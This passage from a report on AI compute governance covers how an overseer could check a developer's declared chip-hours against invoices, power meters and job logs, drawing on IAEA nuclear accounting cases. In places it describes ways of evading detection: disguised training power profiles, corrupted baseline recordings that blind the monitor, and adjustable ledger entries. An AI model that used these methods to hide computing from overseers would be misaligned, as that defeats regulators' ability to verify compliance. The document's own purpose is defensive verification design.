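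Scher and Thiergart distinguish affirmative claims about what a chip was doing, such as training a particular model, from negative claims that only rule out its having taken part in a large training run. They argue that recomputation makes it harder to show with affirmative claims that too few hours remain for a violation. Negative claims avoid this problem because they don't depend on how efficiently the declared work ran.

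Their main example is a limit on data connections. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still answer text requests, but they couldn't work together efficiently on a large training run. If the invented developer did this with the chips serving customers at Site C, the overseer could remove 1 billion H100e-hours from the balance without knowing how heavily the chips were used. That is enough computing for 25 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. However, some permitted work, including inference with images or video, needs faster connections. The limit also wouldn't restrict hidden text inference.

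Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report the simpler comparison of operations and billed hours twice a year. They think it could be ready in about a year and rate its likely effectiveness as medium. They class it as novel, meaning nobody currently uses it to verify compliance with export controls.

Even precise totals may be too crude for some rules. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference is enough to detect covert development or use. In the proposed system, devices on the network cables would record fingerprints of the data passing between machines. The overseer would later pick records at random, and the operator would have to supply the original data and repeat the work in a sealed environment.

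Cankaya designed this for rival governments that don't trust each other's chips or inspectors. An overseer checking a company under its own country's law may not need anything so elaborate. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could read the code running on the chips, which requires much more access but little new technology.

### What researchers have tested

No one appears to have published a trial of a full balance on a working AI data center. The tests so far cover parts of the method, mostly on a few chips.

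For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that weren't in its training data.

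*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method closer to checking a declaration. The program learned the current drawn by the declared work, which was inference and idle time, rather than what training looks like, and flagged anything different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 scored periods of training hidden among inference, typically within 3 seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of the invented developer's 796,000 chips raised false alarms that often, the overseer would get about 90,000 an hour.

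The test model had only 168 million parameters, and a single chip can't reproduce the communication between thousands of chips in a large run. The method also depends on a good recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that some incomplete or corrupted recordings made the program miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. The overseer would have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with known undeclared work.

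A meter for the whole facility would be easier to install than a sensor on each chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter, using at least two readings a second to detect the regular rise and fall in power during training. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it detected at least 87% of runs from a day of readings. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took about two to four times as much computing.

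These power readings came from a mathematical model, not a real data center. The simulated training run also used 90% of the power drawn by AI work, while several small, permitted training jobs ran in the background. At Site A, a 10^26 FLOP run on 16,700 H100s would use less than 6% of the site's maximum IT power, so it would look more like one of those background jobs. The overseer would probably need a fast meter for each hall.

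Larger trials are under way, though they are small compared with a commercial site. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a mid-2026 post by an engineering company, describes a pilot that will record network data and repeat computations on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test that begins with two servers of eight H100s each. An independent team will try to defeat the checks, and Lucid has agreed to publish the results even if they are bad. Lucid also offers researchers space for equipment in a working data center in Sunnyvale, California, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* says the space has one cabinet and might not include any AI chips.

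A cloud company could test the balance without waiting for new sensors. It could choose one hall that it rents to a single customer and compare a month of invoices, meter readings and job logs. If the customer agreed, the company could also run a few undeclared jobs of known size without telling the overseer. The trial would show how large the residual is when everyone is honest, and how large an undeclared job must be for the overseer to notice it.

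## Deciding what a mismatch means and what to do next

The balance for the invented developer ended with 185 million busy H100e-hours and 3,000 GB200s that its declaration didn't account for. Honest developers will have discrepancies too, so the overseer needs a way to tell ordinary ones from those that point to a hidden project.

### Innocent explanations and how to confirm them

Most innocent causes of a mismatch affect only some records. Chips stored in a warehouse, for example, appear on the seller's invoices but use no electricity at the data center. When a developer explains a mismatch, the overseer can therefore test the explanation against a record the developer didn't mention.

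| Explanation | Where the mismatch appears | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered but not installed | Sales exceed chips in use; meter reading normal | Serial numbers in the warehouse; server maker's shipping list |
| Reserved capacity left idle | Invoice exceeds the work done; meter reading low | Power readings from each rack; provider's job records |
| Failed runs | Invoice and meter both exceed the finished work | Job logs, saved model weights and repair tickets from the same dates |
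| Capacity sublet to another company | Invoice and meter both exceed the developer's own work | The other company's contract and payments |
| Different definitions | Two figures differ by about the same ratio at every site | Both figures recalculated under one definition |
| Outdated permit | Permit disagrees, but invoice and meter agree | Utility's current supply contract; a recent satellite image |

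Public statements can also run ahead of construction, as Musk's did at Colossus 2. Dated images can settle a mismatch of that kind.

The explanation also has to match the size of the mismatch. If the invented developer said it had sublet the 66 million H100e-hours that the missing GB200s could supply, the other company should have paid about $86 million at $1.30 per H100e-hour. Some explanations become less plausible with time. Chips can easily sit unused for one or two quarters after they are sold, but a developer that has kept them in storage for a year should be able to say why.

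### Patterns that are harder to explain

An excess at one site is much harder to explain when it appears in several independent records. Suppose a seller's invoices show more chips delivered to a site than the developer declared, the site's metered peak demand is higher than the declared chips could draw, and satellite images show a new row of chillers. A shipping delay could explain the invoices and a badly estimated PUE could explain part of the meter reading, but neither explains all three.

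The invented developer's Site B has a mild form of this pattern. Both the seller's invoices and the meter show an excess, although a small error in the PUE could still explain the meter reading.

The timing of an excess can also help explain it. A wrong figure for power per chip produces an excess in every month that the equipment runs, whereas a training project starts and stops. An excess that lasts only from March to June therefore needs an explanation specific to those months, although hot weather can also raise a meter reading for a few months. The overseer should also be concerned if logs are missing only for the disputed weeks, or if a supposed subtenant has no record of renting the chips.

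### How often a flag is real

Suppose the overseer flags every residual above a certain size. The chance that a flag is real is:

Chance that a flag is real = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the chance of undeclared work before the check, *d* is the detection rate, and *f* is the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of honest declarations that the overseer flags.

Nuclear inspectors have set targets for these rates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Its outside advisers recommended a detection rate of at least 90 to 95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

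A check with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce mostly false flags if undeclared work was rare. If 10 out of 1,000 declarations hid undeclared work, the overseer would flag nine of them and about 50 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flags would be correct.

The table shows how adding a second record with the same error rates changes the answer. The fourth column assumes that when one record raises a false alarm, the other does too half the time, perhaps because the overseer assumed the wrong type of chip in both calculations.

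| Chance before checking | One flag | Two flags, unrelated errors | Two flags, shared errors | One flag, one clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 78% | 17% |

A second flag is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from a record whose sources of error differ from those of the first. The first column is also a guess, since nobody knows how often developers make false declarations, so the overseer should repeat the calculation with several starting values before taking an expensive step.

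Frequent checks produce more false alarms. An overseer who checked two records against the developer's declaration at each of three sites every quarter would make 24 comparisons a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate per comparison and unrelated errors, an honest developer would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm a year. At 1%, the chance would be 21%. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, lowering the rate from 5% to 1% would also reduce the chance of detecting an undeclared project, for example from 95% to 83%.

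Researchers disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent alarms interrupt operations and may lead operators to ignore them or switch off the equipment. Lyman (2005) argued in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that people accept occasional false alarms at airports and should accept them for plutonium too. Airport alarms are tolerable partly because checking one takes a minute. An overseer could likewise accept a 5% false-alarm rate when the response is a letter, but require stronger evidence before closing part of a data center.

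### What nuclear inspectors mean by missing material

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with residuals, which they call material unaccounted for, or MUF. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it with a simple balance:

MUF = starting inventory + additions − removals − final inventory

The glossary distinguishes between items and bulk material. If a plant stores sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result is a problem to investigate. If a plant handles powders and liquids, MUF will almost never be exactly zero because every measurement has some error.

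Chips are counted as items, so measurement error can't explain the 3,000 missing GB200s, although a bookkeeping mistake could. The overseer should ask for an explanation of every missing chip. Busy chip-hours calculated from a meter reading are more like bulk material, which is measured rather than counted, so the overseer should expect some discrepancy in them.

The IAEA judges a plutonium balance against a "significant quantity" of 8 kg, roughly enough that someone might be able to make a nuclear weapon. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% at such plants, which at Rokkasho would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

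The smallest loss that the accounts are likely to reveal is larger still:

Smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × amount processed

The relative error is one standard deviation. Inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations to keep false alarms to 5%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, a loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above that, or 3.29 in total. For 8,000 kg and a 1% error, that is 263 kg. Lyman cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT that gave 246 kg for the same plant. Both figures are more than 30 significant quantities.

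With on-site measurements, the error in the invented developer's busy hours was about 165 million H100e-hours. If that is half the width of a 90% interval, an overseer who flagged any larger mismatch would have a 5% false-alarm rate. The overseer would have a 95% chance of flagging undeclared work only if it reached 330 million hours, enough for eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

Inspectors also add up MUF over several periods. Random errors partly cancel, so their total typically doubles over four equal quarters, while steady undeclared work quadruples. A systematic error, such as a wrong PUE, also quadruples, so the overseer has to find it by measuring rather than by waiting for more periods.

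### The Tokai fuel plant

A plant in Tokai, Japan, shows how hard it can be to confirm even a believable explanation. Its operator, the government-funded company PNC, began making reactor fuel there from plutonium and uranium in 1988. Workers handled the powder inside glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls, and some of it stuck to the equipment.

Three PNC employees, Takahashi, Seya and Hirata, wrote in *A Measurement Method of Holdup in Glove Boxes of the PFPF* (1990) that cleaning everything out was difficult in practice and would have greatly disturbed the plant's work. PNC and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States therefore developed an instrument that could measure the plutonium without opening the glove boxes, with an overall error of about 15%.

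By 1994, the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. A 15% error on that amount is just over 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity (8 kg). Even if all 69 kg was dust in the glove boxes, the IAEA couldn't use these measurements to rule out, with 95% confidence, that 8 kg had gone elsewhere. The IAEA asked PNC to cut open the boxes, remove the plutonium and measure it directly, but PNC resisted.

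The dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. Japanese officials confirmed on May 10 that the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). PNC agreed to shut down the plant, recover the plutonium and install new equipment. It spent $100 million and announced in November 1996 that the material unaccounted for (MUF) was below 10 kg. The IAEA aimed to detect a sudden diversion of such material within one month.

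PNC's explanation was probably right. Even a critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* thought Japan probably hadn't diverted any plutonium to weapons. The inspectors independently judged that PNC's instrument wasn't accurate enough to prove this, and asked for a measurement that was. But PNC agreed to open the boxes only after the discrepancy became public.

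The case also led a North Korean spokesman to accuse the IAEA of partiality toward Japan, in an interview reproduced in the agency's *INFCIRC/452* (1994). North Korea was itself under suspicion at the time. The IAEA said it had already known about the plutonium in the glove boxes. An overseer could reduce such complaints by publishing its limits in advance and applying them to every developer.

A separate discrepancy at Tokai's reprocessing plant shows the danger of accepting an explanation that nobody can check by measurement. In January 2003, the Japanese government reported that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened, but denied that anyone had illicitly removed any (The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003)). A few months later, Japan reduced the gap to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces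 of fuel casing, and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman questioned how Japan could know these figures so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries that an operator could adjust to get the balance it wanted if nobody checked them. The obvious equivalents in a developer's ledger are failed runs, internal inference and idle time.

### Where the comparison with computing fails

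PNC could recover plutonium dust that had been in its glove boxes for years because the material was still there to measure. A chip-hour leaves only records and results. If nobody kept the job logs and detailed power readings, spending another $100 million wouldn't recover them, so the overseer has to require developers and providers to keep these records before a dispute begins.

The significant quantity for plutonium is based on how much it takes to make a weapon, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has no comparable physical basis. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that better algorithms could drastically increase what a developer can do with the same amount of computing. If that happens, the overseer will have to keep lowering the threshold.

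Nuclear inspectors know much more about honest errors than an overseer of AI developers would at first. The IAEA has more than 30 years of inspectors' measurements paired with the values that countries declared, according to the European safeguards research association ESARDA (2022). No comparable collection exists for AI data centers, so the false-alarm rates in the table above are assumptions. An overseer would have to use its first few years of checks to learn how large an ordinary discrepancy is.

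To make a weapon from a fuel plant's plutonium, someone has to take it out of the process, and inspectors can use cameras and seals to look for removals, but a chip can do undeclared work without leaving its rack.

Measurements are much cheaper in a data center than at a nuclear plant. Measuring the power draw of 1,000 H100s for one hour busy and one hour idle would cost about $6,600 at $3.28 per chip-hour. An overseer can also compare measurements with declarations more often. Utilities already record electricity use every 15 minutes, so monthly checks of a data center would be practical. Miller proposed weekly inventories for nuclear plants, but Kuperman and colleagues note that one inventory at a large plant takes about a week. Delay matters even when nobody has stolen anything. At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked for eight months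 before the accounting staff noticed a discrepancy.

### What to ask for, and in what order

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings by first requesting clarification, then investigating the specific issue, and then using more intrusive checks. The table sets out a sequence for a developer's ledger, starting with the cheapest and least intrusive step.

| Step | What the overseer requests | Result that would close the matter |
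|---|---|---|
| Written question | An explanation with supporting documents | Documents from outside the company account for the whole gap |
| Corrected ledger | New figures and a reason for each change | The totals match outside records, and logs from the time support the changes |
| Sampled invoices | Suppliers' own copies of randomly chosen invoice lines | Every line matches the ledger after any mistakes are explained, and the gap disappears |
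| Interval meter data | 15-minute readings for each building | Readings fit the declared chips and work, and a known conversion error explains the excess |
| Site visit | Serial numbers, power per chip and PUE | The chips match the list, and the measured values remove the excess |
| Sampled job logs | Evidence of what randomly chosen chips were doing | Every sampled hour belongs to a declared job, in a sample large enough to find a run of the relevant size |
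| Interviews | Separate conversations with engineers, technicians and finance staff | Their accounts explain the remaining gap and agree with the records |

If an explanation covers only part of the gap, the overseer should subtract that part and keep investigating the rest, with a deadline for each answer. IAEA's *GOV/2025/10* (2025) describes questions, first identified in 2019, about possible undeclared nuclear activities in Iran. The IAEA asked Iran for clarification, gave it the detailed information behind the questions, and visited three of four undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020. The agency was still reporting on the issue in 2025.

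A developer's written answer needs supporting evidence. Crisis Group, which researches international conflicts, quotes the IAEA's director general complaining that Iran had sent a statement about one location "without any substantiating documentation". The overseer should also send its questions to more than one person at the company, including the finance chief and a board member. If a few people who run the clusters are hiding a project, they may also draft the company's reply, and the finance chief and board member could compare that reply with bills and budgets.

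For invoices, the overseer can use the IAEA's formula for choosing a sample:

Sample size = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

*N* is the number of invoice lines, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing a false one, and *D* is the smallest number of false lines that could hide the amount of computing the overseer is concerned about. Suppose the invented developer's two rented sites have 600 invoice lines averaging 7.2 million H100e-hours each. Hiding the 40.1 million hours of a 10^26 FLOP run would require at least six completely false lines. The overseer would need to check 192 lines for a 90% chance of selecting at least one false line, or 66 for a 50% chance. If each false line were wrong by only a tenth, hiding the run would take more of them, but the overseer would need accurate copies to recognize the errors.

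The overseer doesn't always have to take the steps in order. If two independent records show an excess at the same site, the overseer should consider a short-notice visit, before anyone can move equipment.

Interviews come last because they involve individual employees and are hard to evaluate. Baker and colleagues say the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. They suggest letting employees check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. To protect employees who want to report something, the company could send many relevant staff on routine visits of equal length to an office that the overseer controls. For a suspected undeclared site, purchasing staff and maintenance workers might know as much as the AI researchers.

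If the evidence is serious and still unresolved, Baker and colleagues suggest that the overseer could order a temporary shutdown of some or all clusters. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a violator can't gain by committing many small, ambiguous violations. Turning off the 300,000 H100s at the invented developer's Site A would waste about $9.4 million of computing a day, at a rental price of $1.30 per chip per hour. A shutdown would also stop work only at declared sites.

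### Trade secrets and the need to see

Developers have good reasons to limit what an overseer sees. A ledger could show competitors when a new model is coming, and job logs could reveal which research ideas a company is pursuing. Inspectors with access to model weights or customers' data would be attractive targets for spies. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output from a compliance test could leak an algorithm, and that poorly restrained verification could concentrate information and power in the hands of those who run it.

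An overseer can't simply accept a claim of secrecy, because an honest company and a dishonest one can both make it. A small group inside a company could also tell colleagues that a project is confidential and give the overseer the same reason for refusing access. An overseer that has to rely on that group's summary of the logs learns very little.

Refusing access doesn't prove wrongdoing. In 2004, Brazil initially kept IAEA inspectors from seeing equipment at its Resende uranium enrichment plant, citing trade secrets. Inspectors found large parts of the plant behind walls and coverings. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on access later that year, and Kuperman and colleagues describe Brazil as having given up its pursuit of nuclear weapons.

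The first five steps in the table mainly involve quantities and equipment. An inspector can count serial numbers, for example, without learning how a model works, so a developer has a weaker case for refusing these steps than for refusing to show its code.

Job logs need more protection than chip counts. Baker and colleagues cite the IAEA's practice of reading measuring devices on site while the plant's owner watches. Similarly, a developer could keep its logs on its own premises, and a compliance test could give only a yes or no unless the result was unclear. If the overseer needed more detail, the developer's employees could examine the records first, and the overseer's staff could read the code only after that. To guard against a hidden project, the overseer should choose those employees and include people who don't report to the cluster managers.
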